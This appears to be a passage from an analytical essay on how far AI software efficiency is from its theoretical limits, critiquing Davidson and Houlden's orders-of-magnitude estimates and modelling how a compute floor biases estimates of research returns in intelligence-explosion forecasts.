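| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3× to 30× | 0.5 to 1.5 | Judgement |
| Better coordination between copies | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 | Judgement |
| All of them together | | 4 to 14 | |

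None of these is a direct measurement. The threefold gain from relevant material comes from comparing the 24 hours a day an AI system could spend on focused learning with the eight, at most, that people spend. For variation between people, the authors guess that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points. An extra 100 points would then take a little over three doublings, or about a factor of 10.

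Other ranges are supported by reasons but not by a calculation. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse (a connection between two neurons) adjusts only to what happens nearby, while training can adjust every weight in an AI model at once. Evolution also searches blindly, and the human genome holds at most about 10^9 bits, which limits how complicated the brain's learning algorithm can be. These are good reasons to expect that a better algorithm exists, but they don't show whether it would be 3 times or 3,000 times as efficient. The four factors that rest on judgement alone account for about half of the total at both ends of the range.

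Multiplying all the low figures gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the high total to 10, because 14 seemed extremely high to them and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between the AI system and the brain gives 6 to 16. An earlier version of the paper put the high total at 12 before the cut, until a reader noticed that the factors came to 14. Davidson and Houlden corrected the total but kept the cap at 10, so the cap is a judgement they made separately from the list of factors.

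Davidson and Houlden treat the whole range as an upward limit and think the downward limit could be much nearer. The top of the range would be absurd as a downward limit. Sixteen OOMs below 10^28 is 10^12 operations, which by their own figures a brain performs in a millisecond, far too short a time to become an expert.

However, the first 4 OOMs come from a downward comparison of two learners with similar ability that used different amounts of compute. Counting them as upward room also assumes that brain-like learning would keep its 10,000-fold advantage when given 10^28 operations. That is as much computation as 10,000 human lifetimes, and no single brain has learned on that scale.

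### How 13 OOMs became 11

The February 2025 note by Davidson and colleagues uses the same method with different inputs. It starts from a training run of 10^29 operations for "GPT-6". Here "GPT-6" means a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, not the GPT-6 that OpenAI released in 2026. The note puts this model 5 OOMs behind human learning, without giving a range, and adds 4 to 12 OOMs from a draft of Davidson's list. The total is 9 to 17 OOMs, and the note uses the midpoint, 13.

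A month later, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) kept the 5 OOMs but estimated only about 7 more beyond the brain, for a total of 12, although its summary still gives 13. With the same 7 OOMs, starting from 10^28 operations instead of 10^29 gives a total of 11, the middle of the 6 to 16 range.

The estimate therefore fell by 2 OOMs in six months without any new evidence about learning. One OOM of the drop came from lowering the top of the range beyond the brain from 12 to 10, and the other from assuming a smaller training run. The three figures aren't independent evidence, since they rely on the same brain comparison and mostly the same guesses.

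All three also concern training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden reason elsewhere in their paper that a 4-fold gain in training efficiency brings a 2-fold to 4-fold gain in runtime efficiency. If that held over 11 OOMs at a fixed level of ability, an expert-level system that now needs 10^15 operations a second could eventually run on between 10,000 and 3 billion. The low end is close to the pocket calculator they rule out, so runtime efficiency must reach its limit sooner than the training figure would suggest.

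### The brain as a reference point

The brain is a useful reference point because a human who becomes an expert shows, as a successful training run does, that the floor is no higher than the compute used. If the figure of 10^24 operations is right, the first 4 OOMs of improvement don't depend on an algorithm that might turn out to be impossible.

But that figure is an estimate of how much ordinary arithmetic would match the work of a brain, which doesn't do ordinary arithmetic. If the estimate is off by a factor of 10 in either direction, the distance changes by one OOM. The brain's method may also run inefficiently on AI chips. Davidson and Houlden note that evolution shaped the brain's hardware and learning algorithm together, whereas developers could change only the software during a software intelligence explosion. If the best brain-like algorithm wasted 99% of an AI chip's operations,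 2 of the 4 OOMs would disappear.

Counting only a lifetime of learning also leaves out evolution, much as a NanoGPT speedrun time leaves out the earlier runs that competitors used to choose their settings. This omission has a limited effect, because the genome holds at most 10^9 bits, far too few to specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses. Babies therefore aren't born with a fully trained brain. The genome could still contain an excellent learning algorithm that took evolution a very long time to find. AI researchers would have to find one as good, which makes the limit harder to reach but doesn't change it.

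People have long used the brain to forecast AI, with mixed success. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, allowed for software progress, and got a median date of 2050. Epoch AI reports an argument that this was more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. These were forecasts of dates, so their errors don't directly test estimates of how far AI software is from its limits. But Cotra's case shows that a careful analyst can base a forecast on the brain and still misjudge how fast software will improve.

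### The Chinchilla rule and the brain

The largest factor in the table, up to 5 OOMs, comes from applying a rule about language models to the brain. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, a language model performs best when trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model in their paper.

Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and assume that a person takes in one data point a second for 30 years, or about 10^9. At 20 data points per parameter, the rule would call for 2 × 10^15, two million times as many. A much smaller network trained on more data should therefore be able to match the brain with far less compute. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, calculated for them that this would reduce the compute needed by 4.5 orders of magnitude.

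The same calculation can be used to check the rule. If a well-proportioned model could match the brain with 4.5 OOMs less compute, it would need only about 3 × 10^19 operations. The eight chips in the NanoGPT speedrun could do that many in a little over an hour at full speed, but a run of that size produces a small language model rather than a human expert. Either the brain learns much more from each data point than a language model does, or it receives far more than one data point a second, so the 4.5 OOMs can't measure how undertrained the brain is.

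The result also depends heavily on the assumed number of data points. Under the rule, the best model size grows in proportion to the data, so training compute grows with the square of the data. If the brain takes in 10 data points a second instead of one, the equivalent model needs about 100 times as much compute, and the saving falls from 4.5 OOMs to 2.5. At 100 data points a second, it falls to 0.5. If visual input is counted, one could easily argue for a rate above 100.

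Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain might follow a completely different rule, and their range for this factor starts at one order of magnitude. They also give a biological argument that doesn't depend on the rule. Animals don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years, so evolution probably produced brains that get less data than would be ideal. This seems plausible, but it doesn't show how much less.

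### Counting the same gain twice

Several of the factors overlap. A shortage of data and a shortage of relevant data are partly the same problem. A system that can adjust all its weights at once avoids one of the brain's physical constraints and also has a better learning algorithm, but the list counts these separately. Coordination between copies isn't a gain in training efficiency, because it makes a team more capable without changing how any member learns.

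If the two algorithm factors are the same factor, with the wider of the two ranges, and coordination is left out, the list gives about 3 to 11.5 orders of magnitude instead of 4 to 14. Davidson and Houlden allowed for overlap by lowering only the top of the range, but overlap lowers the bottom too.

There is a more serious problem with how the two halves of the estimate fit together. AI developers already give models far more data per parameter than the brain gets, reuse weights across a network and adjust all of them at once. The list counts each of these as an advantage over the brain. But the first half of the estimate puts AI 4 OOMs behind the brain even with these advantages, so the brain must have some other advantage that outweighs them all by a factor of 10,000.

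Reaching the upper part of the range would require finding that advantage and combining it with everything AI already does better, which may not be possible. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, so the brain may need little data because it has so many synapses. If so, a developer who shrank the network to save compute, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, would lose some of what makes the brain efficient.

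The total reaches 14 OOMs only if all seven factors come out at their maximum. If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, measured in OOMs, the total has a 90% chance of being between about 6.6 and 11.2, with a median of 8.9. On those assumptions, 14 is very unlikely, but there is still about a one in four chance that the total exceeds the cap of 10. The cap also lowers the midpoint of the range from 9 OOMs to 7. Some reduction makes sense if the factors overlap, but nothing in the list shows how large it should be.

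### The dispute over the evidence

One critic argued in an online discussion that the paper contains no evidence about the limits. He asked why a better learning algorithm should yield a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, and why the gain from better data should stop at 300 times. Known physical limits, such as Landauer's, hardly constrain either number. He also worried that the equations and simulations would make casual readers think the forecast is much better supported than it is.

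Davidson conceded much of this. He called the range for a better learning algorithm especially ungrounded and said he had included it as a catch-all after a reviewer pointed out that further fundamental improvements were possible. He had produced the less transparent figures by asking people with relevant expertise to guess and having others review the results. He agreed that he had probably understated the uncertainty and added warnings to the paper, which now describes its estimate of the distance as involving "a fair amount of guesswork".

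But he disagreed that there was no evidence, and listed what he thought the paper offered. He argued in part that returns to research might already be below 1, in which case progress would fade early. This is relevant to how far an intelligence explosion would get, but not to where the limit is.

He also argued that 10 OOMs is a lot compared with past gains in machine learning. The paper mentions that researchers had found a gain of about 2 OOMs for GPT-2 over three years and no examples of much larger ones. Another reader replied that those figures measure downward gains, at a fixed level of ability, while the estimate concerns the upward limit. Davidson accepted that this weakened the argument. As evidence that improvements on this scale happen, the same reader pointed to the cost of transistors, which by his estimate fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson agreed that this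 was a good example but noted that transistors had started out far worse than anything evolution had produced.

The remaining evidence is the brain comparison and the list of ways to improve on the brain's efficiency. Both are evidence that AI software can still improve, and they would have counted against a large distance from the limits if AI had already matched the brain's efficiency or if nobody could think of a way to beat it. But they can't show how much improvement is possible. That would take a lower bound on the compute that learning requires, or an equivalent limit on how capable a system a fixed budget can train. The critic was therefore right about the top of the range, though Davidson had a reasonable case for the bottom.

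### Work from 2026

Work from 2026 has done little to narrow the range. The paper by Chan and colleagues, which Davidson co-wrote, gives no figure for how far AI software is from its limits.

Genewein and colleagues consider what would happen if recent trends lasted another decade, assuming algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The gains would add up to about 4.8 orders of magnitude, which fits within even the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range. But Genewein and colleagues also think the current approach to AI could reach its limits by the end of this decade. The trend could still continue if AI moved to a new approach, which might have a higher ceiling, as two-layer solar cells do compared with silicon alone.

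*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason to estimate the two limits separately. Its model distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly enough, and in the long run the one with lower returns determines whether progress accelerates. The paper therefore argues that a regulator could prevent an explosion by capping efficiency progress alone, however fast capability improved. A nearby floor on the compute that research tasks need would have the same effect, even if the upward limit were 16 OOMs away.

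## How a nearby limit biases estimates of research returns

When a task is close to its floor, progress on it slows even if researchers are as productive as ever. For an analyst who doesn't know about the floor, the obvious explanation in the idea production function is that improvements have become harder to find. The analyst then overestimates β and underestimates the returns to research, r.

### Adding a ceiling to the equation

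With a constant share of excess compute removed each year, efficiency grows at g(1 − f). The idea production function can be adapted to include a ceiling by multiplying its growth rate by the same factor:

(1/A) · dA/dt = a · E^λ · A^(−β) · (1 − f)

Without the last factor, a plot of the log of the growth rate against the log of A, with effort held fixed, is a straight line with a slope of −β. The factor bends this line downward. When A rises by 1%, so does f, and 1 − f falls by f/(1 − f) percent. The slope at any point is therefore

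−(β + f/(1 − f))

An analyst who leaves out the ceiling takes all of this slope to be β and calculates

apparent r = λ / (β + f/(1 − f))

At half the ceiling, f/(1 − f) equals 1, so the analyst's β is too high by 1.

The table uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages from Chan and colleagues, which give a true r of 1.39. The table is only an illustration, because those averages come from historical records that may already contain the bias. The last column shows the estimate from the shortcut of dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort, if effort had always grown at a constant rate.

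| Ceiling share f | Doublings left | Apparent β | Apparent r, fitting the equation | Apparent r, dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 1.02 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| 0.28 | 1.8 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.01 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 4.01 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10.01 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The bias can change a forecast even when efficiency is two or three doublings below the ceiling. If efficiency is at 28% of the ceiling, an analyst who fits the equation gets r = 1 and concludes that the feedback loop between AI and AI research would only just sustain itself. The true value is 1.39, which implies acceleration.

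The shortcut is less biased than the fit because it uses the growth rate itself, while the fit depends on how fast the growth rate is falling, which changes sooner. But the shortcut assumes that efficiency grows at a constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues warn that it may fail if AI feedback accelerates progress. It also fails, for the same reason, if a ceiling slows progress.

A real fit would usually be less biased than the table suggests, because it averages over a whole record. Suppose a task gained nine doublings and ended at half its ceiling. The ceiling hardly mattered for most of that time, so the average slope between the start and the end gives r = 1.25, compared with 0.70 at the end alone. An analyst who used only the last three doublings would get 1.07. Discarding old data is often sensible in a fast-moving field, but it makes this bias worse.

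Because effort and efficiency usually rise together, the fit can also account for a slowdown by lowering λ instead of raising β. Either way, the estimate of r is too low.

The size of the bias also depends on how progress approaches the limit. The apparent r drops to 1 at 16% of the ceiling if the share of excess compute that research removes falls near the floor, in proportion to 1 − f, and at 40% if that share rises in proportion to 1 + f.

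### Two errors in opposite directions

At 28% of the ceiling, the apparent r of 1 correctly describes how that task responds to a little more research. But it would be wrong to apply that value to a different task, or to the same task at a different distance from its ceiling.

Data from a nearly exhausted task understate the returns on tasks with more room to improve. The clearest case is sorting by comparison, where merge sort left room for at most 0.04 more doublings in 1945. Researchers who have worked on the problem since then have an r of almost zero, however many of them there were, and this is not evidence about the returns to research on language models. Attention kernels are a less extreme case. With the exponents in the table, a kernel running at 79% of its chip's peak speed would have an apparent r of about 0.29, even if kernel engineers were as productive as other AI researchers.

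Data from far below a ceiling, by contrast, overstate returns for the period when the ceiling gets close. Suppose an analyst correctly estimates r = 1.39 for a task at 1% of its ceiling, and AI then takes over the research on a fixed stock of chips. Without a ceiling, the growth rate would be 5.1 times its initial value after six doublings of efficiency. With the ceiling, it would peak at about 2.7 times its initial value when efficiency reached 28% of the ceiling, then fall to 1.8 times by the sixth doubling, which would be the last one possible.

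A single estimate can therefore be too low for one purpose and too high for another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates r for runtime efficiency at 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of about 2.5× a year by growth in research staff of about 2.4× a year. Its main evidence for efficiency growth is that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell by about 3.2× a year. The paper pools this figure with three estimates of training efficiency, which are lower on average.

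Nobody knows the minimum compute needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond. If the pooled estimate of r, 1.07, had the same bias as a task at 28% of its ceiling, r would be about 1.27 for tasks far from their limits, according to the shortcut column. At 50% of the ceiling, it would be about 1.54. But if today's tasks are far from their limits, 1.07 needs no such correction now and will be too high once they get close.

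Those corrections are smaller than the uncertainty in the paper's estimate of r, which has a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. They still matter because the central estimate is close to 1. In the paper's simulations of many combinations of plausible inputs, an intelligence explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion would occur, more than all the other inputs together.

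Rising compute may bias r upward, as Chan and colleagues point out, because some gains credited to research may have come from using more chips. For a task at 28% of its ceiling, the shortcut gives an r about 16% too low, and the two errors would cancel if extra chips had inflated measured efficiency growth by about 18%. In that case, correcting only one error would make the estimate worse.

### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

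Adding a ceiling to the equation and estimating its level from the data corrects the bias only if the data already show the ceiling's effect.

Suppose a task is at 10% of its ceiling and β is 1.01. The slope of the growth plot is then −1.12, the same as for a task with no ceiling and a β of 1.12. Both would give r = 1.25, and an analyst looking at recent progress couldn't tell them apart. But the first task has only 3.3 doublings left, while the second could keep improving forever, and at an accelerating pace if AI did the research.

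β stays constant for the second task but appears to rise for the first, whose apparent β would have been 1.02 three doublings earlier. To tell the tasks apart, the analyst would have to detect a change of 0.1 in β within one record, which is very hard. Even with the Stockfish chess record, Erdil and colleagues' estimate of a single, constant r had a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly more than the 0.14 by which a ceiling at ten times the present level lowers r in the illustration.

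Errors in measuring effort make a ceiling even harder to detect. With λ = 1.40, 8% more research effort is enough to offset the slowdown in a task at 10% of its ceiling, and 64% more is enough at half the ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI laboratories grow by between two and three times a year. After one year, the higher estimate implies 50% more staff than the lower one. An analyst who assumed the lower rate when the higher one was correct could miss a ceiling until efficiency was almost halfway to it. The opposite error might lead the analyst to see a ceiling that doesn't exist.

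An analyst who tries to estimate a ceiling by fitting the equation to early data will usually get a number, but it will mostly reflect small irregularities in the data and the assumed shape of the curve.

### A chain of S-curves

Even if progress on single tasks slows as they near their floors, a record of AI progress may not show it, because analysts keep moving to new tasks. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, describe how quickly AI systems have reached human-level performance on standard tests. This took 15 years on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), seven years on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and nine months on GLUE (a set of language tests).

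Developers stop reporting results on a test once it is too easy. Epoch AI says this makes long-run trends hard to measure, because few tests stay useful for long enough. Developers drop these tests because scores are near their maximum, not because the compute requirement has reached its floor, so nobody is still measuring when the floor begins to matter.

Switching to new tasks as old ones approach their ceilings could hide the limits on each task. Suppose every task starts at 1/64 of its efficiency ceiling, research halves the compute used above the minimum each year, and analysts switch tasks when the old one reaches half its ceiling. Each task gains five doublings in about six years. After five tasks and 30 years, the analysts have recorded 25 doublings, or a 33-million-fold improvement, though no single task could have improved more than 64-fold.

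The pace within each task falls from 98% of the full rate to 50% before the switch. If analysts average several tasks at different stages, these dips mostly disappear and the record looks like a steady exponential. Its average pace is 84% of the full rate, so dividing that pace by the growth in effort would give an r that is 16% too low. If analysts switched at 10% of the ceiling instead, r would be less than 5% too low.

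A chained record can therefore give a reasonable estimate of r for the newest tasks. It can't show how much more efficient AI has become at any particular task. It also can't show in advance what will happen if new tasks run out, because progress on the last task looks like progress on the earlier ones until it slows.

Some well-known records probably contain chains like this. Hernandez and Brown cite a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems, on which commercial software reportedly became 500,000 times as fast in about 20 years. The software had at most 30,000 seconds to solve each problem, so the total time can't have started above 57 million seconds. A 500,000-fold fall would bring that below two minutes, or 0.06 seconds per problem, which seems too fast for real industrial problems. The published figure probably multiplies the gains from one version to the next. Hernandez and Brown suggest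 that the trend is so smooth partly because it combines many problems of varying difficulty.

The choice of which problems to study can also bias estimates. In a 2013 survey, Katja Grace found fast algorithmic progress in several fields but advised treating the results as optimistic, partly because people notice the problems that are improving quickly. Few people would think to track progress on a task that had already reached its floor.

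Efficiency also tends to improve fast on new tasks. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the same research, the compute needed to match an earlier translation system fell 61-fold in three years, so efficiency doubled about every six months. The compute needed fell eightfold in one year for the board game Go and fivefold in three months for the video game Dota 2. Comparisons over such short periods may overstate the usual pace, but we would expect fast gains if the first system to do something new usually wastes compute.

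OpenAI describes this as a two-stage process, in which a new capability first takes a great deal of compute and later takes much less. If so, rising compute supplies the new tasks that extend the chain. In a software intelligence explosion, better software would have to supply all the new tasks as well as reduce the compute needed for the old ones.

### Image recognition: 16 months or 9

Image recognition is a useful test because analysts have measured its progress both against a fixed target and with a statistical model of many systems. Hernandez and Brown used a fixed target. They measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the current wave of AI research. The target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs. By 2019 the computation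 needed had fallen 44-fold, and efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

Epoch AI's researchers instead fitted a statistical model to image classifiers of different sizes and accuracies, and found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. The gap matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper starts from Epoch's r of 1.4 for computer vision and raises it to about 3 through several adjustments. It then multiplies by 9/16, its largest downward adjustment, to get 1.7.

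Davidson and Houlden attribute the gap to growing hardware, which let researchers look each year for methods that worked well at scales nobody had tried before. Hernandez and Brown report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. A fixed target excludes most of the progress at these new scales, because researchers were reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less and less compute. Davidson and Houlden argue that the slower rate is the relevant one when the stock of chips is fixed.

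A nearby floor could produce the same gap. If the least compute that can match AlexNet isn't far below the 2019 level, progress on that target would have slowed, while the statistical model would still have included gains on harder targets. The 16-month rate would then apply only to an old task with little room left for improvement, and multiplying r by 9/16 would be the first of the two errors described above.

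The published records allow a rough check. Suppose efficiency would have doubled every 9 months without a floor, and a floor alone slowed it to a 44-fold gain by 2019. Under the logistic formula, the ceiling would be 47 times AlexNet's efficiency. The table compares the resulting curve with the best network in each year, using publication years as dates.

| Year | Most efficient network | Actual efficiency, AlexNet = 1 | Efficiency if a floor explains the whole gap |
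|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 1 | 1 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 2017 | ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 32 |
| 2018 | ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 40 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 44 |

The curve fits badly. By 2018 it is far above the actual record, and it then allows an improvement of only 10% in the final year, when efficiency rose by 76%. A task at 93% of its ceiling shouldn't improve that quickly, so a floor is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

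A ceiling could still explain part of the difference in doubling times. Progress on the AlexNet target seems to have slowed, from about 1.05 doublings a year in 2012–2014 to 0.76 in 2014–2017 and 0.53 in 2017–2019. If the ceiling were 100 times AlexNet's efficiency, the logistic formula would give an underlying doubling time of about 14 months. The remaining difference, between 14 months and 9, would need another explanation.

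Even this slowdown is doubtful. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the photographs but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. That correction reduces the first rate from 1.05 doublings a year to 0.78, almost the same as the second. That leaves only the slowdown after 2017, which a 2019 record of 60-fold instead of 44-fold would have removed.

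An error of that size is quite possible. Hernandez and Brown mostly used other people's versions of the networks and did little tuning. When they changed how the learning rate fell during training, measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four. The final gain may also be too large, because the figures count only the final training run and not the automated search that helped produce EfficientNet's design.

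### Telling hardware growth from a floor

The two explanations for the gap make different predictions, though not on every measure.

| Measurement | If growing hardware explains the gap | If a nearby floor explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Later progress on the AlexNet target | Continues at about the same pace | Keeps slowing |
| Easy and hard targets | Similar pace | Easy targets slow first |
| Progress on new, hard tasks if the stock of chips stops growing | Slows | Continues at the faster pace |

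Some evidence on the second row comes from OpenAI, which also measured progress towards the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, and found a doubling time of 17 months. If a floor were slowing progress towards the AlexNet target, progress towards the harder, more recent target should have been faster, but the two rates were almost the same. This favours the hardware explanation, although both trends depend on a handful of networks.

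Cunningham and colleagues list estimates comparing old and new methods at several scales among the data they would most like to have, but one round of comparisons wouldn't distinguish the hardware explanation from the floor explanation. Under both, new methods have a smaller advantage at small scales. The hardware explanation is that researchers designed the methods for large scales, while the floor explanation is that the easy tasks small runs can manage have less excess compute left to remove. Analysts would need to repeat the comparison over several years. If a floor is responsible, gains at small scales should shrink towards nothing, whereas scale-dependent methods could keep bringing small gains indefinitely.

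An analyst would also need to know how much effort researchers put into the target. Hernandez and Brown note that most machine-learning research reports better performance, not reductions in compute. Probably few researchers in 2018 cared about matching a 2012 network with less compute, apart from those designing small networks for phones. If the number working on the fixed target grew more slowly than the field as a whole, progress would be slower even without a floor or any effect of hardware. To estimate r from the AlexNet record, an analyst should divide its growth rate by the growth rate of effort on that target, which nobody seems to have measured.

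The 9-month figure may be wrong too. Erdil and colleagues warn that most measures of efficiency are inferred through a model, so a mistake in the model changes the apparent history of progress. In an example from Epoch AI, one of Ho's statistical estimates for language models assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and a critic argued that this could have made progress look as much as nine times too fast. If the 9-month figure contains a similar error, part of the gap between 9 and 16 months may not exist.

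The estimate of r depends heavily on how much of the gap comes from growing hardware and how much from a floor. If growing hardware explains the whole gap, Davidson and Houlden's reduction from 3 to 1.7 is right for a world with a fixed stock of chips. If a floor explains all of it, r would stay at 3 for tasks far from their floors. Davidson and Houlden later subtract another 0.5 because software will be closer to its limits by 2030, so they count limits twice for any part of the gap that comes from a floor. With a ceiling of 100 times AlexNet's efficiency, for example, only the gap between 9 and 14 months would justify an adjustment, reducing r from 3 to about 1.9.

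Extending the AlexNet record would be the simplest way to learn more. OpenAI set up a public list for this purpose, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), but last updated it in June 2020. Five more doublings since 2019 would bring the total gain to about 1,400-fold and rule out a nearby floor. A lack of progress would be harder to interpret, since the NanoGPT speedrun also seemed stuck just before its record fell by more than 90%. The experiments would cost little, because competitors in the DawnBench contest had already cut the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy, the harder of the two targets, from $2,323 to $12.60.

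## Whether the slowdown is a measuring error or a real decline

If a task needs at least 1 unit of compute, an idea that cuts compute from 101 units to 51 halves the excess over that minimum, and so does a later idea that cuts it from 1.2 to 1.1. But the first counts as almost a full doubling of efficiency, and the second as an eighth of a doubling.

One could call the slowdown a measuring error. Researchers may be finding ideas as often as before, with each idea removing the same share of the excess above the floor. Progress would then seem to slow only because analysts count it in doublings, and the low estimates of r near a floor would come from a badly chosen unit.

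But if the task is running AI researchers, the first idea lets the same chips run 98% more of them, and the second only 9% more. So when AI does the research, the second idea adds far less to the feedback loop, however clever it was.

### Random search above a floor

Models that treat invention as random search give one reason ideas might keep removing the same share of the excess. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) uses random search within a fixed population of technological possibilities to explain why production costs fall. In the simplest version, researchers draw one design after another and keep a new one only if it costs less than the best so far.

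To add a floor, define a design's excess compute as the amount it uses above the minimum, c_min. Suppose that for small x, a random design has excess compute below x with probability bx^k, where b is a constant and k describes how quickly good designs become rare. Designs within half a unit of the floor are then half as common as designs within one unit if k is 1, and an eighth as common if k is 3.

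A single draw fails to get below x with probability 1 − bx^k, so N independent draws all fail with probability

(1 − bx^k)^N ≈ e^(−bNx^k)

This is also the probability that the best design so far has an excess above x. For a quantity that can't be negative, adding up the probability of exceeding x over all values of x gives the average, so

expected excess = ∫ e^(−bNx^k) dx, for x from 0 to infinity

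Substituting x = u / (bN)^(1/k) moves N outside the integral:

expected excess = (bN)^(−1/k) · ∫ e^(−u^k) du

The remaining integral depends only on k, so the expected excess shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k). Doubling the number of designs tried halves the excess if k is 1, cuts it by 29% if k is 2, and cuts it by 21% if k is 3. If the total number of designs tried grows by the same percentage every year, the excess also shrinks by a constant percentage every year, which is the assumption behind the logistic curve.

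Suppose k = 1 and the possible designs are spread evenly between 1 and 1,001 units of compute. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives the exact formula for the best design's expected excess over the minimum after N draws, which is the full range divided by N + 1. In the table, the first design and any later design that beats all earlier ones count as improvements.

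| Designs tried | Improvements found, on average | Expected excess | Compute needed | Doublings of A since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.8 | 100 | 101 | |
| 99 | 5.2 | 10 | 11 | 3.2 |
| 999 | 7.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 9,999 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 99,999 | 12.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.1 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of designs yields about 2.3 more improvements and removes 90% of the remaining excess. The last increase does both, just like the first, but it raises efficiency by only 9%.

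Kortum (1994) explains in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* that the number of improvements is the same for any spread of costs. The latest of I designs is equally likely to take any rank among them, so it beats all the others with probability 1/I. An analyst who counted only improvements would see no sign of a floor. The average size of an improvement, as a share of the excess, doesn't change either. With k = 1, a better design is equally likely to land anywhere between the current best and the floor, so on average it removes half the excess. For other values of k, the average share is 1/(k + 1).

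*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the published version of Kortum's paper, tries to explain why American patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. If a patent is a design that beats all earlier ones, a steady flow of patents requires ever more researchers. Kortum proves that patents bring the same average percentage gain in quality only if the quality of new ideas follows a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. This case corresponds to the model above with a cost floor of zero. With a higher floor, patents would keep arriving at the same rate, but each would eventually add less to productivity.

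Patent data don't clearly fit either version. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) studied US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen, while firms' average growth, after adjusting for patents, had fallen. This supports measuring ideas and growth separately, but it isn't evidence of a floor, because a floor should have weakened the link between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth, and that link stayed fairly steady. The search model doesn't predict the rise in patents per unit of research either, unless firms have begun to patent smaller ideas.

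### Where the search model could fail

Researchers don't choose designs at random, and McNerney and colleagues point out that an intelligent designer should do better by drawing on science and past designs. They also study designs whose parts affect one another. If every change alters the cost of d parts, the exponent becomes −1/(kd) instead of −1/k, so progress is slower, but each doubling of attempts still removes a constant share of the excess.

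The result depends more on how common very good designs are. Suppose the probability of an excess below x is e^(−1/x), which falls faster than any power of x as x approaches zero. The excess then shrinks roughly as 1/ln N, where N is the number of designs tried. Going from a thousand designs to a million halves it, and halving it again requires a trillion designs in total. Under that assumption, ideas near the floor remove less and less of the excess, so the decline is real in either unit. McNerney and colleagues note that their version of k is hard to measure separately from the other factors that affect the pace of progress, so there is little evidence about which case applies to AI software.

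Random search can also stall for a long time even when no floor is nearby. After 1,000 random designs, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will bring no improvement, because the best of the 2,000 is equally likely to be in either half. The NanoGPT speedrun record also stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before falling again, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

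### Counting halvings of the excess

If research removes a constant fraction of the excess compute (the compute above the floor), one could measure progress in halvings of that excess instead of doublings of efficiency. This means tracking the logarithm of excess compute. The two units are almost the same far from the floor. Near the floor, a team that halves the excess every year still makes one unit of progress a year.

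The search model gives this unit some theoretical support. When research effort grows exponentially in the model, so does the inverse of the excess, at any distance from the floor. The unit therefore passes the test that Erdil and colleagues set for a progress measure, but efficiency eventually fails it.

The drawback is that the analyst has to know the floor. If the compute a task needs falls from 2 units to 1.6, efficiency rises by 25%, or about 0.3 doublings, wherever the floor is. But the percentage fall in the excess, the compute above the floor, depends on the floor the analyst assumes.

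| Assumed floor | Excess before | Excess after | Fall in excess | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% | 2.3 |

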